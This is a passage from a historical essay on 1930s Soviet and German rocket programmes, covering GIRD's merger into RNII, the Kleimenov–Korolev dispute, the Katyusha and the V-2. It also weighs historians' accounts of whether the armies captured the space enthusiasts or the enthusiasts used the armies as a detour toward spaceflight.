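Osoaviakhim formalized its support for the Moscow group in June 1932, but the sums were modest. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) describes members selling family valuables to pay for experiments in a wine cellar. About three months after Korolev took over in May, the Red Army's Directorate of Military Inventions began funding part of the work. GIRD officially remained under Osoaviakhim, which shared the cost with the directorate.

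The Directorate reported to Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's chief of armament, who was trying to re-equip the army with modern weapons. In July 1931 he had put another rocket group, the Gas Dynamics Laboratory (GDL) in Leningrad, under the Directorate. From the late summer of 1932, the Directorate was funding both of the country's main rocket groups.

Officials had not sought out GIRD. In *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (2004), the economic historian Mark Harrison used the files of the Red Army and the defence industry to show that projects of this kind usually began with an engineer's proposal. The officials who controlled the money did not know enough about rockets to order a particular one, so they chose among the engineers' proposals.

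Engineers learned that foreign progress was one of their most effective arguments. In May 1931 the head of the GDL, Boris Petropavlovsky, told the Red Army that German firms and research groups were competing for patents and money under a space travel society that included representatives of the armed services. Valentin Glushko, a young engineer at the same laboratory, wrote that Western industry and especially Western armies were keenly interested in rockets. These accounts were too favorable to the Germans. That same May, Becker told his colleagues in Berlin that he had a poor opinion of the VfR.

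In 1932 Rolf Engel, a VfR engineer at Reinickendorf, wrote a report for the Soviet military on rocketry in Germany and elsewhere. He also offered to bring a team of specialists to the Soviet Union, and the offer reached Tukhachevsky. Harrison describes Engel as a member of the Communist Party or a sympathiser. Engel later recalled that politics had never affected the Reinickendorf group's work, but his offer, made in the year von Braun signed with the German Army, makes that harder to believe.

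### Rocket 09

The Directorate wanted a weapon in return for its funding. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The USSR launches its first rocket using liquid propellant*, which Zak compiled largely from participants' recollections, Rocket 09 had to match the effect of a 122-millimetre artillery shell. It was to weigh about 18 kilograms, carry a 6-kilogram payload, reach about 250 metres per second and climb as high as 6 kilometres. Von Braun's group had no such specification until March 1936, when Dornberger insisted on one.

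GIRD's engineers saw the same rocket as a step towards spaceflight. Tsander used to greet his workmates with "Onward to Mars!", and after the first flight Korolev wrote in the group's newsletter that Soviet rockets "must conquer space". The experimental version carried instruments and a parachute instead of the explosive.

Nikolai Efremov, an engineer in Mikhail Tikhonravov's brigade, came across the fuel by chance in Baku. The brigade had designed an earlier rocket, the 07, for ordinary liquid fuel, and its engine gave constant trouble. Korolev sent Efremov to Baku when Osoaviakhim asked for someone to lecture there on rockets and interplanetary flight. A local inventor named Gurvich gave him a three-litre jar of petrol jellied with rosin, which Efremov smuggled home on the train. The jelly simplified the engine because the crew could pack it into the combustion chamber by hand, so only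 the liquid oxygen had to be fed in. The oxygen boiled in its sealed tank until its pressure drove it into the chamber.

The engine still took months to get right. Between the end of May and early August 1933 the group fired it more than twenty times. Valves froze, the chamber walls burned through, and lumps of unburned jellied fuel flew out of the nozzle. On 11 August nearly thirty people packed into GIRD's only truck, with the rocket across their laps, and drove to the Nakhabino range outside Moscow. The ignition failed, and the parachute mechanism blew the nose off the rocket while it was still on the ground.

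Two days later Korolev brought a guest, Yakov Terentiev, a department head from the Directorate. The engine lit, but the oxygen was at about a fifth of the necessary pressure, and the rocket burned where it stood. Korolev explained that his engineers had been unable to get a pressure gauge. Terentiev promised to help, and on 17 August the rocket had one. According to Terentiev, Tukhachevsky meant to watch the third attempt but had to attend a meeting of the Party's Central Committee instead.

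On the 17th a leaking valve kept the pressure at 13.5 atmospheres, short of the 17 or so that the crew wanted. Efremov argued for launching anyway because getting a rocket off the ground mattered much more than any record, and after some hesitation Korolev agreed. The rocket rose slowly, paused at the top of the stand, took off, tipped over and crashed into the trees with its engine still burning. Hot gas had leaked through a joint above the nozzle and pushed the rocket sideways.

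About an hour later Korolev recorded in an office ledger that the flight had lasted 18 seconds and reached a height of roughly 400 metres, judged by eye. Siddiqi gives 13 seconds, and some people later said that the rocket had risen only 20 or 30 metres. The ledger is the best evidence for the time, and a rocket that had climbed only 30 metres would probably have come down well before 18 seconds. The height is less reliable, because the people who estimated it had good reason to guess high.

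Even at 400 metres, the rocket had reached only a fifteenth of the height set in the military assignment. A later version reached 1,500 metres, about as high as the best Repulsors had flown two years earlier. It was still no replacement for artillery shells. But the group could now show its sponsors a rocket that flew, as the talks about its future neared their end. Tikhonravov missed the launch because he had gone fishing with two colleagues. One of Zak's sources attributes this to a bitter power struggle inside GIRD before the merger.

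### The Gas Dynamics Laboratory

The Gas Dynamics Laboratory (GDL), with which GIRD merged, had worked for the military from the start. RussianSpaceWeb's *Gas Dynamics Laboratory* traces it to a May 1919 letter in which the chemical engineer Nikolai Tikhomirov asked the new government, during the civil war, to support his rocket weapons. He had patented some of his ideas in 1915, and the tsar's navy ministry had studied them. In March 1921 the government gave him a laboratory in Moscow, in a two-storey house with 17 machine tools. The laboratory later moved to Leningrad and took the name GDL in 1928. It had 10 people in 1921, 77 in 1931 and about 200 in 1933, more than three times as many as GIRD.

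Its main product was the solid-fuel rocket. Black powder was weak and smoky, so Tikhomirov's chemists spent years learning to press smokeless powder, the propellant used in guns, into thick charges that would burn evenly. In March 1928 they fired a rocket shell about 1,300 metres. By 1932 they were firing 82-millimetre rockets from a fighter plane, and by the end of 1933 nine types of solid-fuel rocket for land, sea and air had been through official tests. They also strapped powder rockets to a heavy bomber to shorten its take-off. An army could use such rockets within a few years, and an officer could judge them by watching them work.

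The GDL had its own spaceflight enthusiast, Glushko, who had written to Tsiolkovsky at fifteen and published an article on conquering the Moon the following year. He joined the laboratory in 1929, at twenty, to work on electric rocket engines, but his superiors soon moved him to liquid-fuel engines for military use. He built dozens of small engines, labelled ORM for "experimental rocket motor", and by 1933 two of them gave 150 kilograms of thrust. After trying many combinations of liquids, he settled on kerosene with nitric acid. He intended one of the engines for a naval torpedo and for helping a fighter take off. He also designed a rocket to rise 100 kilometres, which had no obvious military use. So at least one of the enthusiasts took the Army's money from the start of his career and kept his larger ambition, three years before von Braun did the same.

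### Why one institute

By 1932 Tukhachevsky was funding one group in Moscow that built rockets and another in Leningrad that was good at engines. The groups had first made contact around 1931, about two years before they merged. According to Siddiqi, their talks about working together were long and elaborate, and Tukhachevsky lobbied hard for a single institute. Rocket 09 flew exactly five weeks before the merger order, but the flight can at most have helped, because the talks were already well advanced by August.

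Siddiqi thinks that Tukhachevsky wanted a place to develop both solid-fuel and liquid-fuel missiles for the artillery. Harrison suggests that he also hoped both to pay for the research and to own the laboratory that did it, which would have given him a monopoly over rocket research. In the Soviet system, separate bodies usually filled these two roles. The two explanations are compatible, since Tukhachevsky believed in rockets when most of his colleagues did not, and so had good reason to want control of the whole field.

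Harrison calls the merger the planned economy's version of a friendly takeover, in which a large company buys a private start-up. That describes the mood fairly, since GIRD's engineers got salaries, workshops and test stands, and Korolev, at twenty-six, got the second-highest post in the new institute. But unlike most start-ups, GIRD could not look for another buyer. An official report of November 1933 described its members as enthusiasts with "no material base and no staff".

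Joining the institute was voluntary, and some of the amateurs stayed outside it. I. A. Merkulov led a number of them in a section of Osoaviakhim's committee on the stratosphere. They built small solid-fuel rockets and some of the first ramjets for rockets (jet engines that use their own forward speed to compress the air), until that work stopped in the late 1930s.

### Two decrees in six weeks

On 21 September 1933 the Revolutionary Military Council, which headed the Red Army, issued order no. 0113, signed by Tukhachevsky, to set up the Reactive Scientific-Research Institute (RNII) in Moscow. The GDL became its Leningrad branch on 1 October, and the branch's staff moved to Moscow early in January 1934.

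By then the Army no longer owned the institute. On 31 October the Council of Labour and Defence, a government committee that ranked above the military one, had issued decree no. 104, which placed RNII under the People's Commissariat of Heavy Industry. Sergo Ordzhonikidze headed this commissariat, which ran much of the country's arms production. Siddiqi attributes the transfer to resistance within the military, where commanders senior to Tukhachevsky saw little future in rockets and did not want him to have his own institute. Harrison points out that the government had recently made similar arrangements for research on aircraft and aircraft engines, so it may have been following a pattern.

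RNII was only partly a military institute. The Red Army remained its main customer and bought much of its research under contract, but Ordzhonikidze's ministry had the power to give its director orders. At Kummersdorf the same few officers controlled the test stand, paid the staff and decided what to build, while in Moscow the state had split those powers between two organisations. This mattered a good deal when the engineers began to quarrel, because each side could look for a protector.

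RNII's engineers could also say more in public than von Braun. In the spring of 1934, as the German Army was classifying von Braun's thesis, Korolev spoke at a national conference in Leningrad about instruments for high-altitude rockets. That December he published a short book, *Rocket Flight in the Stratosphere*, which discussed sending people to great heights and admitted that Soviet technology was probably not ready for it. He and his colleagues took part in a second conference on high-altitude rockets in 1935. But *The Red Rockets' Glare*, Siddiqi's history of Soviet enthusiasm for space, describes the leading figures as carefully separating their secret rocket work from what they said about space in public.

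### Kleimenov against Korolev

Tukhachevsky appointed Ivan Kleimenov, who had run the GDL since 1932, as director and Korolev as deputy director. The chief engineer was Georgy Langemak, an expert on powder rockets who also came from the GDL. About three months later, in January 1934, Langemak took Korolev's post, and Korolev became head of a section that worked on winged missiles.

The accounts differ on the cause. Siddiqi describes a dispute over the institute's purpose. He says Kleimenov understood little about rocketry, thought solid-fuel artillery shells should come first, and demoted Korolev for disagreeing. RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the Rocket Research Institute, RNII* puts more weight on personalities. It cites a report that Korolev sent Kleimenov on 17 January 1934, which came to light only after the Soviet Union ended. In it Korolev harshly attacked the institute's workshop and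 demanded that Kleimenov dismiss its entire management. Zak thinks the criticism was apparently unfounded. Kleimenov responded by asking the Party's Central Committee to dismiss Korolev.

Both accounts are probably right in part. Siddiqi relies on a Russian study of Korolev's career, and Korolev's later fame as the builder of Sputnik's launcher makes it easy to assume that he was in the right. The report of 17 January suggests that he was a difficult deputy. But Harrison's documents from the Army archive continue to September 1934, long after Korolev's demotion settled the workshop question, so the conflict must have involved more than his temper.

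According to Harrison, the row drew in the local Party organisation and divided the institute's two patrons. Tukhachevsky, a senior commander, sided with Korolev and the enthusiasts. Ordzhonikidze, the civilian minister, backed Kleimenov, who wanted weapons soon and was cutting back work on liquid fuel because he expected it to have little military use. Tukhachevsky's support for the enthusiasts makes it harder to see the merger as soldiers suppressing dreamers, but he was unusual among commanders, and he did not win. The GDL had supplied the director and far more of the staff than GIRD, and some of its people still regarded the GIRD veterans as crackpots.

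Harrison also reports Siddiqi's later explanation for the bitterness of these fights. Nobody knew in 1934 which kind of rocket would be useful, and the institute did not have enough money to try them all properly. Engineers could not settle their arguments by experiment, so they settled them by going to officials.

### Powder, acid or oxygen

The quarrel reflected a real technical choice between propellants. A powder rocket can be stored for years and fired at a moment's notice, with no valves to freeze or tanks to fill, but it burns out within a second or so and is hard to control. Liquid oxygen with petrol or alcohol gives a faster exhaust, so people who hoped to reach Mars preferred it. But liquid oxygen boils away within hours, so soldiers would have to fill the rocket just before firing it. Nitric acid, Glushko's choice, stays liquid at ordinary temperatures, but it corrodes metal, burns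 skin and gives a somewhat slower exhaust than oxygen.

RNII's engineers therefore disagreed over whether to use powder or liquid fuel, and those who worked on liquid fuel disagreed over whether to use acid or oxygen. The second dispute did not divide soldiers from spaceflight enthusiasts, since Glushko wanted to go to the Moon as much as anyone. In May 1935 Kleimenov reorganised the institute into four departments. The first three handled solid-fuel missiles, solid-fuel boosters for aircraft and launchers for solid-fuel rockets, and the fourth handled all the liquid-fuel missiles.

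Tukhachevsky was unhappy with this. In August 1935 he approved Design Bureau No. 7 (KB-7), which would work only on rockets that burned liquid oxygen. He put it under the Army's own artillery directorate, giving the Army a liquid-fuel rocket group two years after it had lost control of RNII. Leonid Korneev headed the bureau. He had signed the ledger after the flight of rocket 09, and Kleimenov had since sacked him. Several other engineers followed him from RNII.

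KB-7 then designed the R-05, one of the first Soviet rockets intended purely for studying the upper atmosphere. It was to carry instruments from civilian scientific institutes, but it never flew. Neither Becker nor Dornberger would have paid for such a project. Glushko wrote in his history of Soviet rocketry that the bureau had failed to produce the desired results, but Siddiqi thinks it did quite well in the circumstances. Glushko's verdict needs some discounting because he had been building rival nitric-acid engines at RNII. Still, the bureau had given the Army nothing it could use by the time the Army stopped funding it in 1939.

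### What became of GIRD's rockets

Work on liquid-oxygen rockets continued at RNII, but on a small scale. The GIRD-X, the last design to carry GIRD's name, flew on 25 November 1933, two months after the merger. Tikhonravov kept using oxygen, although Glushko preferred acid. By Zak's dates, a version of the 07 reached 3,000 metres in the summer of 1935, and another rocket, the Aviavnito, reached 2,400 metres in August 1936.

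These heights compare well with the two kilometres that von Braun's A-2 had reached at the end of 1934, but the Soviet engines were much weaker. The Aviavnito's gave 300 kilograms of thrust in 1936, when the largest at Kummersdorf gave about 1.5 tonnes. RNII had around 400 staff in the mid-1930s, against about 80 in the German group at the end of 1935, but most of RNII's staff were working on other things, while the Germans concentrated on building larger versions of one kind of engine.

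Korolev had wanted a rocket-powered aeroplane since before GIRD, and he lost the most in the merger. Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, found that RNII's founding terms of reference left out rocket aviation. The institute took up his work on it only in 1935, after a campaign inside the Red Army and the Academy of Sciences. In the meantime Korolev worked on winged missiles (now called cruise missiles), which he could more easily present as weapons because they had no pilot.

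The missiles mostly failed because nobody could keep them on course. The first, numbered 06/1, used the engine of rocket 09 and had no control system. It took off from a 20-metre wooden ramp in May 1934 and covered about 100 metres. The second attempt that month, with a simple control system, failed. In May 1936 a heavier model with a better control system, the 216, climbed to 600 metres, strayed 1.4 kilometres from its path and exploded. Korolev's team spent months launching unpowered models to find out why, but another 216 failed in October, and the institute abandoned the design in early 1937.

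Korolev's position in the institute improved in 1936, when RNII put its liquid-fuel missile work into one department under him. In June its technical council considered his preliminary design for a glider with one of Glushko's acid engines, the first step towards the rocket plane he had planned at GIRD. The institute planned to spend two-fifths of its 1937 research budget on aviation projects. The glider flew under rocket power in February 1940, but with another designer's engine, because Korolev and Glushko had both been prisoners since 1938.

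### The rockets behind the Katyusha

RNII's work on solid-fuel rockets continued without these interruptions from 1933 to 1940. The institute took over the GDL's two main types, the RS-82 and the RS-132, named for their diameters in millimetres. Its engineers improved the powder and fitted the rockets to fighters and bombers. In the summer of 1939 Soviet fighters fired RS-82s at Japanese aircraft in the Far East and reportedly brought down two in the first encounter.

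The institute's engineers never made the rockets accurate. Soviet officers, like Becker in Berlin, saw poison gas as a way to compensate for this, and the institute designed a chemical version of the 132-millimetre rocket, with a truck that could carry 24 of them. Firing many explosive rockets at once was another way to compensate. From 1938 engineers put rails for the RS-132 on trucks, and in 1941 the Red Army adopted the result as the BM-13, which soldiers called the Katyusha. Its rockets carried a warhead of about 22 kilograms some 5 kilometres. The Red Army first fired it in battle on 14 July 1941, at the Orsha railway junction, where German troops were gathering.

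Harrison's chapter offers a reason why this line prospered while GIRD's did not. Small, cheap rockets were worth having if an army could fire them in large numbers, and a very large rocket might be worth having if it could hit a target the size of a city. A medium-sized liquid-fuel rocket was too expensive to use up on a field target and too weak to do much else. All of GIRD's rockets and their successors at RNII were of this kind, so Kleimenov's judgement that they had little military value was reasonable for the rockets he had. In Germany, Dornberger avoided the problem by asking for a rocket as large as the A-4. Harrison thinks it unlikely that Soviet designers would have done the same, even with fewer obstacles.

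Langemak, who had taken Korolev's post in 1934, did much of the work on the Katyusha's rockets, but the police arrested him in the purge and he was shot before the weapon was used. His assistant Andrei Kostikov took over the institute and received public credit for the Katyusha. For decades Soviet books called him its father, which angered the industry's veterans, and historians could not publish an uncensored account until the late 1980s.

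## Two accounts of who used whom

Historians disagree about who got the better of these arrangements. Some hold a capture account, in which the armies took the enthusiasts they wanted, closed the field to the rest and decided what the rockets were for. Others think the enthusiasts used the armies, accepting weapons work as a detour on the way to space because the armies had the money. Michael Neufeld and Asif Siddiqi, the leading historians of the German and Soviet programmes, each accept something from both accounts but lean in opposite directions.

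### The case for capture

The capture account fits Germany best. Once Army Ordnance had closed the field to others and tied its money to a military use, its engineers' ambitions hardly mattered to the Army. An engineer who wanted to go to Mars could build a missile as well as anyone, and he had nowhere else in Germany to build rockets.

Some histories credit the Army with more foresight than it had. According to *The Heavens and the Earth* (McDougall, 1985), a political history of the space age, Ordnance assigned Dornberger in 1929 to develop a liquid-fuel rocket that could outrange any gun, and he then visited the amateurs in Berlin and set von Braun to work on a doctorate. But in 1929 the Army mainly wanted a short-range powder rocket, and Dornberger didn't settle on the size of the big liquid-fuel one until 1936. The capture account does not depend on that foresight, since an office can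 take over a field before it knows what to do with it.

Neufeld (2008) accepts most of the capture account. *Creating a Memory of the German Rocket Program for the Cold War* argues that writers of the 1950s and 1960s romanticised Peenemünde, a weapons centre, as a centre for space travel, partly by treating von Braun's life story as the story of his whole staff. Von Braun took about 120 engineers, scientists and technicians to the United States after the war. Most of them had had nothing to do with rockets or spaceflight until the German programme hired them under Hitler. Only a "tiny band" were true believers. If so, the enthusiasts as a group can hardly have been using the Army, because by the war they were a small minority at Peenemünde, which employed about 17,000 people at its peak.

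Petersen also explains how the Army gained control of its engineers' aims without giving many orders. He thinks only a fraction of the specialists at Peenemünde were committed Nazis. But the specialists lived and worked together in a closed, secret place during the war, and they gradually adopted the group's belief that their missile was essential to Germany's survival. He calls this "enculturation", a term from anthropology. An engineer could still hope to reach the Moon and also come to want the missile for its own sake.

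Neufeld qualifies the capture account in the case of von Braun. Asked in a 2007 interview on HistoryNet whether von Braun's talk of spaceflight was sincere or an excuse for having worked for the Nazis, he answered, "It was a bit of both." Neufeld had become convinced that von Braun's obsession with spaceflight was real when he found that von Braun wanted to land on the Moon himself. But von Braun also came from a line of Prussian officers and had grown up a right-wing nationalist, so he had no trouble going along with Hitler's government. Neufeld also thinks that Peenemünde could scarcely have existed without von Braun, since very few engineers can manage thousands of people. If the Army could not replace him, he must have had some power to bargain with it.

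The rocket enthusiasts also helped to create the Army's interest in rockets, and the Army later took over their field. The University of Houston's *German Rocketry*, a radio script by John Lienhard that cites Neufeld's research on the rocket craze, traces the V-2 to that craze and concludes that it was not the fruit of military vision "at all". That goes too far, because Becker had his own reasons to want rockets.

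Siddiqi accepts much less of the capture account for the Soviet Union. In an interview with Fordham Now, his university's news service, he described amateur clubs that asked the government for money and got nothing. The clubs then proposed that the state pay for their rockets and use them to launch weapons. By his account, the engineers thought of the military use and persuaded officials to support it.

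*Sputnik in Russian Cultural History*, Pollock's review of Siddiqi's book, describes the Soviet state in the book as "reluctant and lethargically responsive". Pollock finds this convincing for the 1920s but less so for later years. Popular groups and publishers had some independence in the 1920s and almost none by the 1940s, and he thinks Siddiqi sometimes asserts a link between popular enthusiasm and the post-war rockets without demonstrating it. Siddiqi himself presents much of the evidence for capture, including Kleimenov's demotion of Korolev and the transfer of RNII to an arms ministry, but he doubts that the state wanted rockets before the enthusiasts persuaded it to.

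### The case for a detour

The American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge gave the detour account its fullest statement in *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976), and *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (Bainbridge 2002) restates the argument. He thinks that a social movement drove the early development of space technology, and that ordinary commercial, military and scientific motives do not explain it. By a social movement he means a body of people with some formal organisation who want to change what society does.

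He describes four stages. First, Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and the young Oberth independently worked out similar ideas, which he calls parallel behaviour. Their readers then found each other through publications and formed a loose craze, which sociologists call collective behaviour. The craze became a social movement when enthusiasts founded societies in Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Finally, governments set up space programmes, and the movement became an institution. The "military detour" came between the societies and the space programmes, when "shrewd and dynamic entrepreneurs", above all von Braun and Korolev, won the support of the German and Soviet governments.

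Bainbridge's underlying argument is that someone has to invest in spaceflight long before it can return a profit, and that normal institutions will not. He supports this with American opinion surveys. In 1973, shortly after the last Apollo landing, only 7.8 per cent of Americans wanted their government to spend more on space, and 61.4 per cent wanted it to spend less. By 1998 the share who wanted more had risen only to 10.8 per cent. These figures show that the public was not demanding flights to other planets, but they do not show that a movement got the money instead, since a government can have its own reasons to pay for something its voters do not much want.

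Von Braun himself bluntly expressed the detour account in a 1950 memoir. Recalling the Berlin group's talks with the Army in 1932, he said they had no moral scruples about how others might use their invention and cared only about "how the golden cow could be milked most successfully". The physicist Freeman Dyson took a similar view in his review of Neufeld's biography of von Braun in The New York Review of Books. Dyson thought that von Braun's main purpose from the age of eighteen until his death was interplanetary travel, and that von Braun pushed for a rocket that could reach space whether or not the Army had a sensible use for it.

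The other main testimony is Dornberger's. He said that the first members of his group "dreamed about long-range rockets and space ships" without knowing or caring what would come of their work. He also said that they never had a written requirement for a weapon. Because he was the Army officer in charge, this shows that Ordnance trusted its own man, but it is weak evidence of how much say the enthusiasts had. The dream he described also included long-range rockets, which an artillery officer could want for their own sake.

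He tells another story that counts against the detour account. After a successful launch in 1937, his planning departments started to sketch rockets that could carry loads to a space station, along with intercontinental missiles and a winged version of the A-4. In the autumn of 1943, with the A-4 still full of faults, he stopped all of this work, including the plans for the space station. He found the decision difficult, but he could make it on his own authority.

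Bainbridge has since softened his position. He replied to Neufeld and McDougall that they concentrate on later phases, that the movement was certainly crucial at the very beginning, and that people can reasonably debate how long it kept its influence. He also writes that institutions often absorb or "co-opt" successful movements, whose enthusiasm then sinks into bureaucracy. This comes close to admitting that the enthusiasts started the work and the armies ended up owning it. Neufeld would agree with much of that, but he objects more harshly to Bainbridge's book, which he says Bainbridge put together from older histories with "not one scrap of archival research".

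Bainbridge also has a reason to look for a movement behind the rockets, though this does not make him wrong about the 1920s. His essay calls for a new spaceflight movement that would record people's personalities on computers and send them to the stars, and he asks how the old movement succeeded in order to learn whether a new one could.

### Sputnik and Saturn

The later careers of the same engineers are the best evidence for the detour account. Korolev, Glushko and Tikhonravov, who had all worked at RNII in the 1930s, were still working on Soviet rockets in the 1950s. Korolev was in charge of building a missile that could carry an atomic bomb to the United States, and the government had no interest in satellites until 1954. That year the three men began to lobby officials behind the scenes, stirring up public interest in space and using foreign press reports.

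Korolev collected American newspaper articles about plans for a satellite and used them to argue that the Soviet Union had to launch one too. Engineers at the GDL had used reports of German progress in much the same way in 1931. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, let Korolev have a couple of rockets for a launch, and on 4 October 1957 one of Korolev's missiles put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit.

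Siddiqi found that Khrushchev was lukewarm about the satellite even after its launch. *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, printed a short technical announcement below an article about preparing for winter. The paper declared a great victory over capitalism almost a week later, after the Western press had shown how much the satellite mattered. As Siddiqi put it, "The Soviets reacted to the reaction." This fits the detour account very well, since the state had paid for a weapon and a group of old enthusiasts used it to launch a satellite that their superiors had hardly wanted.

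Von Braun had a similar success in the United States. The American army brought him over in 1945 and for several years had him refurbish captured V-2s. According to Dyson, von Braun worked out that Congress controlled the money and public opinion controlled Congress, so he began to campaign for space travel in magazines and on television. In 1958 his team launched the first American satellite. Two years later the army transferred the team to the new civilian space agency, NASA, where he led development of the Saturn rockets that took twelve men to the surface of the Moon.

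Von Braun and Korolev each got much of what they had wanted in 1930. The armies also got what they wanted, and ended up with weapons far more destructive than anything Becker had imagined. In an interview with the National WWII Museum, Neufeld estimated that the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental ballistic missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade. Gorman and Leary call the V-2 the basis of Cold War missile technology and trace the first satellites and the Moon flights back to it. Neufeld cautions that histories have often given the Germans too much credit, since much of American rocketry came from the air force's own missile programme.

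The two governments also paid for spaceflight for their own reasons, not because of a movement's ideals. The American government wanted prestige in its contest with the Soviet Union. *Imagining an Aerospace Agency in the Atomic Age*, a study of how NASA came about, quotes President Eisenhower's science adviser George Kistiakowsky, who thought that building very large rockets to carry people was mainly "a political rather than a scientific enterprise". The enthusiasts reached space when a government had its own use for the trip, just as they had got their test stands when an army had its own use for a rocket. Historians look at von Braun and Korolev because they succeeded, but most members of the VfR never worked on a spacecraft, so any detour they took did not lead to spaceflight.

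### The V-2 as a weapon

The A-4 first flew successfully on 3 October 1942, when it left the atmosphere and came down in the Baltic about 125 miles away. Dornberger's engineers then spent two years working on its faults. In one long series of test firings, a tenth of the rockets lost thrust and fell back on the launch site, a fifth exploded on the way up, and two-fifths flew the whole course but blew up two or three miles above the ground. Hitler ordered the A-4 into use before the engineers had fixed these faults.

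The Army fired V-2s at its enemies from 6 September 1944 to 27 March 1945. Dornberger put the total at 3,745, but 580 of these were for testing and training, so about 3,165 were fired in combat. About 1,115 fell on England and the rest on targets on the Continent, mainly Antwerp. They killed about 5,000 people, fewer than two per rocket, while at least twice as many prisoners died in the programme that built them.

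Each V-2 carried about 750 kilograms of explosive. By Dornberger's figures, about a third came down within a circle of six miles around the target, though his specification had allowed a miss of less than half a mile. Neufeld says the error was typically about ten miles, so only a target the size of London was worth aiming at. An American B-17 bomber could carry perhaps six times the load, and Allied bombers became able to kill several times as many people in a single night as V-2s killed in the whole war.

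Dornberger defended the rocket on cost. He put its price at about $38,000, against $1,250,000 for a bomber, and claimed that in 1940 and 1941 a German bomber could fly over England at most three times before the British shot it down. If so, each bombing flight cost more than $400,000, and the rocket was the better buy even though a bomber carried six times as much. But he cites no source for the loss rate, and his price seems to leave out the 300 million marks the Army spent on Peenemünde. Divided among the rockets fired in combat, that sum adds about $38,000 each at the official exchange rate, which doubles his price.

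Dyson made the opposite comparison. He worked for RAF Bomber Command during the war and knew Germany was desperately short of fighters. Each V-2 took at least as much skilled labour and material to build as a modern fighter, so whenever he heard one explode in London, he counted one fighter that Germany could have built instead. Neufeld also thinks Germany would have done better to build ordinary aircraft, and calls the V-2 "a boondoggle".

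The failure matters to the detour account because an army that controlled its engineers and knew what it wanted should have got something useful. Instead, the German Army paid an enormous sum for an inaccurate way to deliver a modest bomb, while von Braun got the first machine to reach space. Dyson saw the rocket as a toy for the Army and a big step towards Mars for von Braun. He also describes a meeting in August 1941 at which Hitler asked whether the missile would bury itself in the ground before it exploded, and von Braun admitted that he had not thought about it. Three years later, the Army had to fit an insensitive fuse because a sensitive one could go off if the missile began to break up in the air, and by Dornberger's own account the missile usually made a big hole in the ground.

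The critics have good answers to this. Armies often buy bad weapons even when no space enthusiasts are involved. Neufeld thinks the V-2 "came too early—not too late". It made military sense once engineers had nuclear warheads, larger engines and much better guidance, and in the Cold War it became one of the most important weapons ever built. He also suspects that in the early years the Army meant to fill it with poison gas, which would fit what Becker told his colleagues in 1930, though no documents from that period survive to prove it.

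Even Dyson explains the waste without Mars. The German air force had jet aircraft and guided rockets, and he thinks the Army wanted its own advanced weapon to match. There is also some evidence that von Braun thought he was building a useful weapon. A captured German officer told the British that von Braun had admitted only very late in the war that the V-2 would fall short of the promises made to Hitler. This account is second-hand, but a man who was merely using the Army for its money would have known much sooner.

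Dornberger's view of the V-2 fits poorly with the detour account. He denied that it was a waste, calling it a sound artillery weapon that Hitler's neglect had delayed by at least two years. He thought it might have changed the course of the war if the Army had fired it in large numbers from 1942. Anyone who quotes him on the spaceships to support the detour account also has to explain why he was so sure he had built a good missile.

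### Who wrote the history

Most of this testimony dates from after 1945, and Neufeld has traced its origins. He starts with Willy Ley, the VfR's former vice-president, who left for the United States in 1935 and first published his history of rockets in 1944. In December 1946 von Braun visited him in New York, their first meeting in about fourteen years, and they talked about the German programme until 2:45 a.m. Ley wrote to a friend that he had found von Braun neither an outspoken anti-Nazi nor a Nazi, and that "the man simply wanted to build rockets". Later editions of Ley's book drew on von Braun and other Peenemünde veterans, so Ley is not an independent witness to what happened there.

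Dornberger first tried to write his memoir in English. In 1951 von Braun recommended the manuscript to his own German publisher, who had Franz Ludwig Neher, a popular aviation writer and former Nazi propagandist, rewrite it. It came out in 1952 with the subtitle "The Shot into Space", and Ley edited the American edition of 1954. The book does not mention the prisoners who built the missile, an omission that according to Neufeld can only have been deliberate. Both Dornberger and von Braun also left out their visit to Hitler in August 1941. Dornberger blamed Hitler for ignoring the rocket until July 1943, and the earlier meeting would have contradicted that account.

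Von Braun published three memoirs in the 1950s, two of them ghostwritten. In 1947 he told the American army that he had joined the Nazi Party in 1939, though he had joined in 1937, and he never mentioned in public that he had been an SS officer. His security file remained secret until the 1980s, so hardly anyone could check. The line about the golden cow appeared in the *New Yorker* in 1951 but was missing from the version of the memoir that a British journal printed in 1956.

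That line is unusual because it does von Braun little credit, and people seldom invent unflattering things about themselves. Even so, it served a purpose in 1950, because a man who had cared "solely" about space could not also have cared about Hitler's war. The American government employed him and his colleagues, so it also had an interest in that version. The historian Brian Crim's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex*, published by the Library of Social Science, describes reports from the summer of 1945 whose writers had already noticed the group's arrogance and duplicity.

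The memoirs also shaped the later histories. Winter thanks von Braun and Rolf Engel for their help, and he had little choice but to rely on participants because the clubs kept few papers. Bainbridge drew on the histories available in the early 1970s, before historians had seen the security files. The older books' agreement that the amateurs had purely peaceful motives is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because many of these books rely on the same few men.

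Some evidence from before 1945 does support the memoirs. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested von Braun and several colleagues, apparently because they had said while drunk at a party that Germany would probably lose the war and that their main task was to build a spaceship. They were not trying to impress an American audience when they said this. Dornberger says he got them released by telling Hitler that everyone indispensable to the V-2 had become a space fanatic. He was trying to save his engineers, so his claim is poor evidence about the rest of the staff. But the arrests are good evidence that von Braun still wanted to go to space after eleven years with the Army, and that by then he could get into serious trouble for saying so.

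The Soviet evidence is better in one respect. Siddiqi could use archives that opened in the 1990s, including Korolev's letters about the satellite, so his account of the lobbying does not depend on anyone's memory. But an engineer's letter to an official shows what he thought would persuade the official, which may not be what he wanted himself. The Soviet and German memoirs are also biased in different directions, since von Braun had to play down his government's part in his work and Soviet authors had to praise the Party's foresight.

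### Where the accounts part

The two accounts differ on what the enthusiasts wanted, whether anyone but an army would have paid for their rockets, and whether they could refuse. The detour account assumes that the engineers wanted space and put up with weapons to get there, so it loses force if they were proposing weapons before any army asked for them. It also assumes that only armies could provide enough money, since von Braun had less reason to take the detour if a company, a city or a foundation could have paid for a large rocket. The capture account depends most on whether the engineers could refuse, because an engineer who could not leave was in the Army's power, whatever he still hoped to build. If he could leave when he liked, he may well have been using the Army.

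## Whether the enthusiasts already wanted to build weapons

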